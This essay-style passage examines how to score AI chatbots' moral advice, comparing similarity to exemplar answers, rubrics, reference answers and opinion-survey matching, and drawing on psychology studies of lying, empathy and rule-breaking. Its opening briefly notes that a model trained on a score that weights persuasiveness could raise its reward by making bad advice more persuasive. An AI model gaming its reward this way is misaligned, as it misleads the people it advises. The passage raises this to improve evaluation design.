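| Sound but clumsy | Second | 1 |
| Unsound and clumsy | Third | 1.41 |
| Unsound but persuasive | Worst | 1 |

The worst answer ties for second place. Giving soundness more weight breaks the tie, which may be enough if the evaluator only wants a pass mark. But as long as persuasiveness has any weight, persuasive bad advice will score higher than clumsy bad advice. That is a problem if developers use the score as a training reward, as Chang and colleagues did with BLEU, because a model could then increase its reward by making its bad advice more persuasive.

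### A network that learned its own map of moral cases

In all these examples, somebody chose the features. A system could instead use verdicts to learn which cases belong together. Guarini (2013) describes a small neural network, the Moral Case Classifier, that does this.

In each case, one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. There are 14 possible motives and consequences, such as revenge or saving many innocent lives. The network takes in a case one phrase at a time and should output 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it isn't. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Training was much faster when the network had to give a verdict after each phrase instead of only at the end, and some versions of the network could learn the task only this way.

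The network represents each case by the activity of 24 internal units, so each case is a point in a 24-dimensional space. The network developed this space while learning the verdicts, without any labels for which cases were similar. Guarini found that the direction in which the 326 cases varied most separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case toward the impermissible side, while self-defense, the relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it toward the permissible side.

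To measure how close a case was to each group, Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out the group is:

$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the group varies in each direction. In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a case is 3 units from the average of a group with a standard deviation of 3, and 2 units from the average of a group with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, so it fits the more varied group better even though that group's average is farther away. This would be useful for scoring advice, since good answers vary much more for some questions than for others.

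But even in this learned space, a case was not always closest to the group with the right verdict. Some of Guarini's cases resemble a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die without the use of your kidneys. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. The network classified all 37 of the killing cases as impermissible. Yet when Guarini measured one of them, it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

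A case's verdict can differ from those of nearby cases because the network applies a second set of weights after placing the case in the space. According to Guarini, killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favor at both stages. Escape has more influence than killing on where the network places the case, but less on the verdict. An evaluator who measured only distance would miss the second stage.

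Guarini argues that the network behaves as if it had contributory standards, though the weight of each feature can vary. When Guarini replaced "kills" with a blank that the network had never seen, the network accepted the act that freed someone from a burden. It rejected the act when the case was only that Jack kills Jill. Killing and escape therefore seem to contribute separately. Guarini adds that if features had no usual direction, a learner would have to store a verdict for every case and couldn't generalize to new ones. This is the same problem as needing all 1,024 exemplars.

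This is good evidence that a network can classify such cases without reversals, but weaker evidence that morality has none. Guarini supplied the verdicts, and if none of them required killing to count in an act's favor, the network could fit them without learning a reversal. The argument also works better against extreme forms of holism than against Dancy's, which allows for default reasons.

Guarini also uses similarity to test whether other considerations have outweighed a reason or switched it off. In one example, a man is stuck in the only exit from a cave. In one version, the people inside can escape only by killing him. In another they have to injure him badly, and in a third they only have to ask him to make an effort. Guarini judges the killing to be morally more similar to the injury than to the request. If saving everyone had switched off the reason against killing, it would be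 hard to explain why the killing is so unlike the request. So the reason against killing probably still counts, even if it is right to kill him.

Even if killing always counts against an act, the same feature can make killing worse in one case and less bad in another. In Guarini's example, planning makes a robber's killing of bank tellers worse. But in a war of self-defense, planning how to fight within the laws of war may make the killing less bad. An evaluator who gave planning a fixed weight would be wrong about one of these cases.

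### When a kind lie improves someone's reputation

To test whether context reverses a feature's effect on people's judgments, researchers need to vary the feature and the context separately. For each of the two contexts, they can then subtract the average rating without the feature from the average rating with it. Opposite signs suggest a reversal. If the signs match, the context has at most strengthened or weakened the feature's effect. If one difference is near zero, the context may have disabled the feature, or something else may have canceled out its effect.

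Lying is a good test case, because an evaluator might be tempted to reward honesty everywhere. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical*, asked people to judge someone who had played a simple game. The player knew that a computer had picked the number 4, and told a partner that it had picked either 4 or some other number. The partner then had to guess the number. In some versions, the partner earned an extra dollar by guessing wrong, so a lie was likely to help. In one experiment, 269 people rated the player's moral character from 1 to 7:

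| What the player did | A lie would not affect the partner | A lie would earn the partner $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| Lied | 3.62 | 4.88 |
| Effect of lying | −1.02 | +0.98 |

These results follow the same pattern as the brother and sister example, with two ratings above the midpoint of 4 and two below it. Lying lowered the rating by only 0.02 on average across the two contexts. A researcher who ignored the context would have concluded that people don't care about lying.

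But an earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that this was not a true reversal. Some players could help their partner by lying and others by telling the truth, so lying and good intentions varied separately. Good intentions raised ratings by 1.50 points, and lying lowered them by 1.01. The effect of lying did not depend significantly on the player's intentions. People still rated kind liars (4.80) above selfish truth-tellers (4.31) because the good intention outweighed the lie.

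In the experiment shown in the table, no player could help by telling the truth, so the +0.98 combines the effect of lying with the effect of helping. If lying took away about 1 point there too, helping added about 2. An evaluator could therefore handle these cases with fixed weights on honesty and helpfulness. A score that counted only honesty would rank the helpful lie below the selfish truth.

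People also seem to notice that a kind lie is dishonest. In another of the experiments, they rated kind liars as less honest than selfish truth-tellers (3.50 against 5.06) but more moral (5.03 against 4.30). They were judging a person's character when about a dollar was at stake, and they may be stricter about a chatbot lying to them about their health.

### Empathy for people who do bad things

There is better evidence of a change of sign for empathy. Wang and Todd (2021), in *Evaluations of Empathizers Depend on the Target of Empathy*, ran seven experiments in which someone replies to a person they have just met. In most of them, a woman called Ann talks about her life and Beth replies. Ann organizes events for a children's hospital or for a white supremacist group, or in one experiment campaigns for or against vaccination. Participants rated how much they liked, respected and trusted Beth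 and would want to be her friend, and the researchers averaged these four ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower that average was when Beth expressed empathy than when she gave a different reply:

| What Ann talked about | Beth's other reply | Ann's work viewed positively | Ann's work viewed negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress at work (hospital or supremacists) | Neutral | +0.87 | +0.21 |
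| Stress at work (for or against vaccination) | Neutral | +1.42 | +0.24 |
| Success at work | Neutral | +1.88 | −0.54 |
| Stress at work | Condemning | Not tested | −0.75 |
| Stress about cancer treatment | Condemning | Not tested | +1.20 |

When Ann was under stress at work, replying with empathy rather than neutrally helped Beth less if people disliked Ann's work, but it didn't hurt Beth. Neither of the two small positive effects was statistically significant. The effect became negative when Ann had good news. People thought less of Beth if she congratulated a white supremacist on a successful event than if she answered, "Okay, I see."

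Even this may not be a pure reversal. Wang and Todd point out that people may have taken Beth's "Good for you!" as approval of Ann's work, which would be a separate reason to think less of her. In a later experiment, they compared empathy with a reply that was equally positive but not empathetic, and found that positivity explained some but not all of empathy's effect. But that experiment was about stress, so it doesn't show what caused the reversal with good news.

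The comparisons with condemnation show how specifically an evaluator has to describe the context. In both, Ann is a white supremacist and Beth can reply with either empathy or condemnation. People preferred condemnation when Ann's stress came from her work and empathy when it came from cancer treatment, so an evaluator who recorded only that the user was a white supremacist would get one of these cases wrong. But since condemnation itself affects people's opinion of Beth, these comparisons can't show that the effect of empathy reversed.

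The result also depended on what people rated. People still thought Beth was warmer when she congratulated the white supremacist than when she gave the neutral reply (4.49 against 4.09). Evaluators who asked how warm a chatbot's replies were would find no reversal, but those who asked how much people respected the chatbot might. Neither question is the same as asking whether a reply is permissible.

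Children's judgments of empathy also depend on who receives it. Smith-Flores, Bonamy and Powell (2025), in *Children's Evaluations of Empathizers*, told stories to 159 American children aged four to seven. The children usually judged empathetic characters positively, but more negatively when the characters empathized with someone acting immorally. Older children adjusted their judgments more. The researchers had expected this pattern if children think that empathizing with someone pursuing a bad goal means supporting the goal. If so, children are judging what empathy reveals about a person, and its effect on their judgments depends on the situation.

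Pleasure is a standard philosophical example of a reason that reverses. In *Pleasure From Another's Pain*, Gromet and colleagues (2016) found that people judge someone who enjoys another person's serious suffering to be immoral and even evil. People judged observers this way even when they had done nothing to cause the harm. This effect was separate from the effect of wanting the victim to suffer.

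This supports the claim that an onlooker's pleasure can make things morally worse. It doesn't show whether pleasure itself reverses or whether, as Hooker holds, sadistic pleasure is a different feature that always counts against an act. People also condemned those who had caused harm and were merely indifferent to it, so part of the objection may be to a lack of concern for the victim. An evaluator would have to decide whether "pleasure" and "sadistic pleasure" are one feature or two, and would find a reversal only by treating them as one.

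### Breaking rules for a good reason

People often excuse rule-breaking, which is different from counting it in an act's favor. Awad and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, asked people when it is all right to cut in line. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) reports that the study had 403 participants and used stories set in places such as a deli and an airport. The stories varied in how long cutting would delay the line, how badly off the person cutting would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting would defeat the line's purpose. In one story, a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar, and in another, someone thinks they left a jacket in the bathroom.

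The people in these two stories have different excuses. The diabetic customer's need outweighs the unfairness to everyone else. Someone who only wants to pick up a jacket isn't asking to use the bathroom, so the reason for waiting in line may hardly apply. But neither excuse makes cutting in line a point in the person's favor. It would be at least as good if the diabetic customer could get sugar without cutting in line.

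Even without reversals, Awad and colleagues found that the simple rule "you may cut if you aren't asking for the main service" could not explain why people's judgments about cutting in line differed between stories. To predict which exceptions people accept, an evaluator would need to consider several features and have exemplars that cover different combinations of them.

In another experiment, reported in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups were the same size, but pictures showed each group's members arranged in the spots of a die. Some participants learned from feedback that the "correct" choice was the die with more spots, and others that it was the die with fewer. They kept following the rule after the feedback stopped, but when it would have saved fewer people, they preferred to save more. This looks like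 outweighing, although the rule was so arbitrary that participants may never have considered it a moral reason.

Larger sets of judgments also contain interactions between features. In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths studied data from the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a driverless car should spare. They used a neural network's predictions to find patterns that a simpler model had missed. One was that people hold children less responsible than adults for crossing the road illegally. A model with one fixed penalty for illegal crossing would miss this, but the pattern only requires the size of the penalty to change, not a reversal.

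### Whether language models follow the exceptions

Researchers have also used the stories about cutting in line to test language models. *When to Make Exceptions* presents a method of prompting a model to consider what a rule is for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. Prompted this way, the model predicted people's verdicts better than the other language models in the test did. But language models have improved so much since 2022 that the result is a poor guide to what current chatbots can do.

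A good test of a current model would include both exceptions and changes of context that should not affect the verdict. A model that changed its verdict whenever a story mentioned something bad would correctly stop congratulating the white supremacist on her event, but it would also wrongly condemn her when she talked about cancer. Researchers should also vary the feature and the context separately, as Levine and Schweitzer did, to find out whether the model has learned that a reason can reverse or that one reason can outweigh another.

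If a chatbot does follow reversals, pooled exemplars can penalize it. Suppose an evaluator has collected good replies to people with good news, and most of them are congratulations. A chatbot that congratulates the hospital worker but not the white supremacist will get a low score for its reply to the white supremacist, and a chatbot that congratulates everyone will score higher. As chatbots get better at adapting to context, more of their good answers may get low scores if exemplars are pooled across contexts.

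### How often a feature changes direction

How common reversals are depends on which features the score counts. In Levine and Schweitzer's experiments, the effect of lying seemed to reverse when the table combined it with helping, but it kept the same direction when they measured good intentions separately. Adding a relevant feature can therefore show that an apparent reversal is really one feature outweighing another. An embedding has no list of named features to add to, so an evaluator using one would have to measure directly how often moving an answer closer to the exemplars makes it worse.

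We can't tell from these experiments how often that happens with real questions, because the researchers chose contexts in which they expected people's judgments to change. Even so, judgments usually didn't clearly reverse. In four of their main experiments, Wang and Todd compared empathy with a neutral reply to someone whose work or views people disliked, and the effect on respect and liking significantly reversed in only one. Lying counted against people even when they meant well, and people can excuse cutting in line without thinking it is good. I suspect context weakens or removes a feature's effect much more often than it reverses it, but the evidence comes from a handful of situations.

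To estimate how often a reason reverses, an evaluator could take a random sample of real questions and write two answers to each that differ in only one feature, such as whether they express sympathy. People would judge which answer was better, and the evaluator would count how often the feature had the opposite of its usual effect. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding no reversals in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. Finding none in 300 questions would suggest that the rate for that feature is below about 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time.

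Even a rate below 1% could be too high if most of the reversals involve people in danger. A random sample of 300 questions might include very few from someone who has not slept for two nights or who is looking for a person they want to hurt. The evaluator should sample such questions separately, because their reversal rate can hardly be inferred from a low rate among requests for recipes and travel tips.

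## Choosing the good answers to compare with

A score based on distance to exemplars depends as much on the exemplars as on how distance is measured. BLEU scores, for example, matched users' preferences much more often when strong models wrote the references than when a very small model did. An evaluator has to decide whether the exemplars should be ordinary good answers or ideal ones, how many to keep, and who judges which answers are good.

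### Ordinary answers and ideal ones

Rosch and Mervis found that the most typical fruits and vehicles are those that share the most features with the rest of their category. Lawrence Barsalou showed in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) that typicality works differently in categories people build around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. The most typical diet foods are those closest to an ideal (zero calories), regardless of how close they are to the average diet food. Typicality also rises with how often people have met an item in that role, but not with its general familiarity. A second experiment showed that what determines typicality within the same category can change with context.

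Good advice seems to be a category defined by a goal, like the things people would save from a burning house. Children, pets and family heirlooms have little in common except that people couldn't bear to lose them. Similarly, telling Ana's friend to find an editor and telling him to ask about her savings are alike mainly in that both would help. If good advice is like this, an evaluator can't expect good answers to resemble each other.

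Suppose an evaluator could place answers on a line from 0 to 10 by quality, with 5 and above being acceptable. The good exemplars are at 5, 7 and 9, so their average is 7.

| Quality of new answer | Acceptable? | Distance from the average | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Barely | 2 | 5 |
| 4.5 | No | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Closeness to the average ranks the unacceptable answer above the perfect one. Closeness to the ideal ranks all four correctly, but it gives the barely acceptable answer nearly the same score as the unacceptable one. If the chatbot tells Ana's friend that he is free to say he would rather not comment on the book, its answer is permissible but not much help, so it would score badly against an ideal answer. An evaluator who read that score as a measure of acceptability would judge the chatbot misaligned for an answer that breaks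 no moral rule.

Closeness to an ideal therefore measures how good an answer is, while closeness to an average measures how typical it is. To measure acceptability, an evaluator could accept any answer within a set distance of the ideal, here 5. But real answers also differ from an ideal in harmless ways, such as length, so a cut-off that works for one answer may be wrong for another. It seems better to include some mediocre answers among the good exemplars. Under the maximum-similarity rule, an answer close to a barely acceptable exemplar then scores as high as one equally close to an excellent exemplar. This is right for a test of acceptability, but not for a test of quality.

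### A panel of answers from worst to best

An evaluator can also keep exemplars at every level of quality and find where a new answer falls among them. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) use this method in *VALUEFLOW* to measure how strongly a text supports or opposes a value such as benevolence. For each value, they collected 10,000 texts, had language models rank small batches of them, and turned the rankings into scores from −10 (strongly opposes) to 10 (strongly supports). To score a new answer, a language model ranks it three times, each time against a different set of five of these texts, chosen to cover the whole scale.

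A formula called the Plackett–Luce model turns the rankings into a score. If text $i$ has strength $\theta_i$, the probability of a ranking $\pi$ of $k$ texts is

$$P(\pi)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{\theta_{\pi_l}}}$$

Each fraction is the probability that a text comes first among those not yet ranked. The method picks the strength that makes the observed rankings most probable. Suppose the judge puts a new answer between anchors with strengths of 2 and −1. The judge would produce that ranking 62% of the time if the new answer had a strength of 0, 46% if it had a strength of 2, and 45% if it had a strength of −1, so 0 is the best estimate of the three.

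Kim and colleagues compared this with asking language models for a score directly:

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score that different models gave a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts that some models scored as supporting the value and others as opposing it | 48% | 29% |
| Average change in score when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
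| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts supports the value more | 77.4% | 84.2% |

In a separate study with 25 human evaluators, the scores in the database differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings from four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. Ranking is the steadier method, although models still disagreed about the direction of more than a quarter of the texts.

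These scores measure how strongly a text expresses a value, not whether the text is acceptable. Telling Ana that her book is worthless might score very high for honesty. To judge acceptability, an evaluator could build a panel of answers to a single question, ranging from plainly wrong through barely acceptable to excellent, and check whether a new answer ranks above the barely acceptable ones. This would avoid the choice between an average and an ideal. But the judge would have to understand the answers, so the method would no longer measure distance between texts.

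### Sound answers that resemble no exemplar

If the exemplars are a random sample of good answers, and a fraction $p$ of good answers are of a certain kind, the chance that $n$ exemplars include none of that kind is $(1-p)^n$. For a kind that makes up 5% of good answers, the chance of missing it is 77% with five exemplars, 36% with 20 and 5% with 60. If the exemplars miss it, a sound answer of that kind would probably get a low score just because it resembles none of them. Reversals can greatly increase the number of exemplars needed.

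Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, show what happens to unusual answers under this type of score, though not on moral questions. They collected people's ideas for using a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and short pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction. They used half of each collection as reference answers and counted a new answer as inside the human range if its embedding lay within a fixed distance of at least one reference, which amounts to setting a pass mark on the maximum-similarity score. They then tested the other half of the human answers and answers from five fairly small language models.

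| Task | Human answers inside the range | Model answers inside the range | References that human answers came close to | References that model answers came close to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 90% | 94% | 89% | 35% |
| Unrelated words | 93% | 98% | 89% | 39% |
| Fan fiction | 90% | 97% | 89% | 47% |

The models passed more often than people did, but their answers covered far less of what people had written. On the rope task, one model at a low randomness setting passed 99.6% of the time, but its answers came close to fewer than a tenth of the reference answers. More randomness made answers more varied, but fewer passed. An evaluator who looked only at pass rates would prefer the models with the most conventional answers.

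Even with 2,000 reference passages of fan fiction, about one in ten human passages fell outside the range. Some of these may have been bad, since nobody screened them for quality. A larger radius would have included more of them, but it would also have included answers that differ in important ways. Human and language-model judges who checked pairs that scored as close found the same use for the rope in 77% of the rope pairs, but clearly similar events in only 32% of the fan fiction pairs.

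Adding more exemplars doesn't solve this on its own. Under the maximum rule, a new good exemplar can never lower an answer's score. It raises the scores of sound answers of a new kind, but also those of bad answers that resemble it. An evaluator should ask writers for answers unlike those already in the set, and add bad exemplars close to the new good ones.

### Near-miss pairs

The most informative bad exemplars are almost good. In a near-miss pair, a good and a bad answer differ in a single morally decisive point. For Ana's friend, the good answer might be "Tell her before Friday where you lost interest". The bad answer might be the same except that it says "after Friday", when she will already have resigned.

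Let $g$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the good and bad answers, and $x$ the embedding of a new one. As in the prototype model, the squared distance from $x$ to $b$ minus the squared distance from $x$ to $g$ depends on $x$ only through $(g-b)\cdot x$. Wherever $g$ and $b$ have the same coordinate, $g-b$ is zero, so that coordinate of $x$ has no effect on the difference. If the good and bad answers have the same tone and length, a new answer gains nothing by copying them. With ten yes-or-no features and a pair that differs only in the tenth, the difference is 1 if the new answer matches the good one on the tenth feature and −1 if it doesn't, whatever the other nine are.

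In a real embedding, changing "before" to "after" may move a text only slightly, and in a direction that other wording changes also move it. An answer that never mentions timing will still be closer to one side, but the evaluator can learn nothing from that. Each pair also covers only one fault, so an answer that gets the timing right but tells him to mock the book could pass. Like any pooled exemplar, a pair written for one question may give misleading results on another.

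Bad examples seem to help a language model learn to answer questions. In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave models sample questions with answers that people had rated for appropriateness, then had the models answer new questions. In this part of the study, 240 people rated the new answers from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o saw only a well-rated answer to each sample question, its answers scored 0.04 points lower than with no samples. When it also saw a badly rated answer, they scored 0.10 points higher, a small but statistically significant gain. Neither method helped Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. The good and bad answers were clearly different, since one might refuse to help and the other give an opinion. The experiment also used the samples to instruct a model, not to score its answers.

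### Exemplars and opinion surveys

So far the evaluator has known which answers are good. When people disagree about that, one option is to give up choosing and measure how closely a system matches the opinions that a population actually holds. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, did this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They put 101 of its questions to four language models in 13 combinations of language and country. For questions whose options have no order, they used total variation distance:

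$$TV(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_y|P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that go to option $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the share of people's answers that do. For ordered options, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the options are.

GPT-5.4's average distance from a country's answers was 0.343 when it answered in English with no country mentioned. The distance fell to 0.313 when the researchers told the model to answer as if it came from the country, and to 0.270 when they asked it to predict what someone from there would say. The model matched the population best when predicting, so a low distance may show that a model knows what people think without showing what it would advise them to do.

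The scoring also favors majority answers. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a model's single answer with the distribution of people's answers. For unordered options, the distance is 1 minus the share of people who chose the model's answer. Suppose 70% of a country's people say that university matters more for boys than for girls. A model that agrees has a distance of 0.30, and one that disagrees has a distance of 0.70. A model that answered many times and matched the population perfectly would have a distance of 0 and give the mistaken answer 70% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues are clear that their benchmark is descriptive and that a good score does not make a model morally correct.

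When the majority is mistaken, chosen exemplars can work better or worse than a survey distribution. An evaluator who sees the mistake can leave that answer out of the good set or store it as a bad exemplar. But if the evaluator chooses exemplars by majority vote, the mistaken answer becomes the only standard, and the answers of the 30% who were right don't affect the score, whereas a survey distribution would at least record them.

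Even that record can be misleading. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works on how AI systems can represent disagreement, gives an example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that reverses the two groups' opinions still matches the combined population perfectly, with 50% for each option, though its distance from each group is 0.6. In another of the review's examples, people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten supports.

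If language models write or judge the exemplars, the exemplars may reflect majority opinion. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), language models agreed with people about real moral dilemmas when most people agreed with each other. When people were divided, the models tended toward the majority's view and drew on a narrower range of values than people did.

### When groups disagree about what is good

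When two groups disagree about which answers are good, the evaluator can pool both groups' good answers or keep only those that both accept. Under the maximum rule, pooling lets an answer pass if it is close to one that either group likes, even if the other group finds it offensive. Keeping only the shared answers may leave just a few cautious ones, and any answer with a definite opinion would then score low.

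Another approach checks whether a single answer represents everyone. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 60 questions in which a language model predicts, from 1 to 5, how well an answer represents each of the people who gave their views. The benchmark then averages these ratings within each cluster of opinion. An answer that sets out several views fairly could score well. This approach suits a question about tax policy better than one from Ana's friend, who has to decide what to say by Friday.

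The evaluator can also keep a separate set for each group, which was the main purpose of SPICA. Chen and colleagues recruited 544 Americans in four groups, Republicans and Democrats who did or did not take part in religious activities. For each question, they rated five kinds of answer, such as a refusal, a detailed factual reply or an opinion. The usual way to choose samples for a new question is to retrieve the most similar old questions, and Chen and colleagues added two measures, stability and contrast. Stability is high when members of a group give the same ratings, and contrast is high when each member rates some answers much higher than others. If two people both rate a refusal 1 and an opinion 5, stability and contrast are both high. If both rate everything 3, the ratings are stable but have no contrast. If one rates the refusal 1 and the opinion 5 and the other does the reverse,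 there is contrast without stability.

In the final test, 120 people rated answers to new questions. With GPT-4o, samples chosen by similarity raised ratings by 0.019 points over no samples, while SPICA's best version raised them by 0.072. The difference of 0.053 on a five-point scale was not statistically significant. The results for each group are more interesting:

| Group | Similarity alone | SPICA |
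|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Both Republican groups gained 0.16 points, but only the gain for non-religious Republicans was significant (p = 0.044). With four groups, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is about 19% if the tests are independent. This is weak evidence that SPICA's samples are better, though it suggests that samples chosen by similarity can suit some groups and not others, even when each group supplies its own ratings. When Chen and colleagues merged the four groups into one, the extra measures added little.

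Party and religion may also be poor ways to divide people. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) inferred written descriptions of people's values from their past judgments and grouped people by those descriptions. These groups predicted judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups. An evaluator using the value-based groups would need several judgments from each person to know which exemplars to apply. People also differ in how similar they find two cases, so even members of one group might disagree about how close an answer is to their shared exemplars.

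Separate sets do not protect against a group's own mistakes. SPICA's stability measure favors questions on which a group's members agree, but they may agree on something false or cruel. If nearly everyone in a group thinks a chatbot should tell a woman to stay with a violent husband, that advice has high stability. It probably has high contrast too, because people who hold such a view tend to hold it strongly.

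## Judging answers by their reasons instead of their resemblance

Someone who objects to advising a woman to stay with a violent husband will point to the danger she is in, and probably won't complain that the advice is unlike better advice. An evaluator can mark a chatbot's answers the same way, by asking whether each one addresses the considerations that matter in the case.

The usual tool is a rubric, a list of stated criteria against which someone marks an answer. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

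$$R(a)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(a)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A person can decide whether an answer meets each criterion, but researchers often leave this to a language model, which they call a judge.

### Marking advice about Ana's novel both ways

A rubric for advice to Ana's friend might have five criteria. The table applies this invented rubric to three answers. The "Editor" answer advises the friend to urge Ana not to resign until an editor has read the book. The "Vague" answer is "Be honest, but be kind about it". The "Insult" answer copies an exemplar almost word for word, then adds that he should tell Ana she lacks the brains to write.

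| Criterion | Weight | Editor | Vague | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana can get an honest opinion before she resigns | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| He doesn't pretend to like the book | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He doesn't demean her | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| He asks how she would live without a salary | 2 | No | No | No |
| He has a definite next step | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Rubric score** | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
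| **Closeness to the nearest exemplar** | | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Unlike closeness, which ranks the insult first, the rubric ranks the editor first. But it still puts the insult above the vague answer, which is dull but permissible, because a weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious fault by doing well elsewhere. To measure acceptability, an evaluator would have to make some criteria compulsory, so that any answer that demeans Ana fails whatever its total.

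The wording of the criteria also matters, because a very specific criterion works almost like an exemplar. If the first criterion were "He tells Ana his own opinion of the book", the editor answer would fail it and drop to 0.58, the same score as the insult.

### Reference answers as evidence

A judge can read the question, the exemplar and the new answer, and treat the exemplar as evidence of what a good answer needs instead of measuring how close the new answer is to it. For example, OpenAI's example answer for the distressed user who thinks newscasters can read minds includes a crisis line. A judge could infer that a reply must address the distress, and accept one that instead helps the user arrange to see a doctor today.

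In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model turn each reference answer into a rubric. One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the patient should get only part of the dose. An answer that copied the reference but recommended all 780 would have nearly the same wording but lose at least the 5 points for the dose.

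Similarly, a lawyer who relies on a precedent says which facts decided the earlier case and argues that the new case shares them. The other side can reply that the cases differ in a way that matters. If an evaluator treated pooled exemplars like this, the curious reply about coincidence would count as good for the first newscaster user *because* that user showed no distress. The second user did show distress, so the precedent wouldn't apply, however similar the two messages were. A critic can dispute a stated reason more easily than a cosine similarity of 0.9. But somebody has to judge which facts decided the earlier case, and two evaluators may disagree.

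### How rubrics compare with reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues tested several of these methods by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. They tested the trained models on 1,000 other conversations from the set.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
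|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating, with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A judge's rating, with a rubric a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A judge's rating, with a rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| A judge's rating, with a rubric a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added about 8 points, and turning the reference into criteria added another 4. The best rubrics came from references, so an exemplar may be most useful as a source of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the judge that saw a reference answer, but the gap in the table is only 0.3 points.

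HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which probably favors models trained with rubrics. A multiple-choice science test avoids this problem. On that test, models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than models trained with an unaided judge, but only slightly higher than models trained with a judge that had a reference answer. None of these methods used word overlap or embeddings, so the results compare rubrics with reference answers only as aids to a judge.

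Another of their tests is more relevant to near-miss pairs. For about 3,000 health questions, they took an answer that practitioners had approved and edited it to make a worse version. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges gained the most.

Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes rubrics that penalize bad steps in a mathematical argument even when the result is correct. A chatbot can also give good advice for a bad reason. It might tell Ana's friend to speak to her before Friday because that would give him time to persuade her to give up writing permanently.

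### Tests that mark moral reasoning

According to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*, most tests of moral ability mainly check whether a model's judgments match people's, rather than examining its reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) uses rubrics to grade the reasoning. For 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each rubric.

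A rubric should be able to give high marks to good arguments for opposite conclusions, which is hard to do by comparing answers to one exemplar. To test this, experts wrote good arguments for one choice in each of 30 dilemmas, and other experts wrote good arguments for the other choice. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The averages could be this close even if every rubric was biased, because the researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random, so about half of the rubrics could have favored each group's conclusion. Comparing the two scores within each dilemma would be a better test.

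The 2025 models in *MoReBench* met about 80% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations logically. The researchers scored the reasoning that models produce before answering, and longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. This may explain why smaller models often beat larger ones from the same developer.

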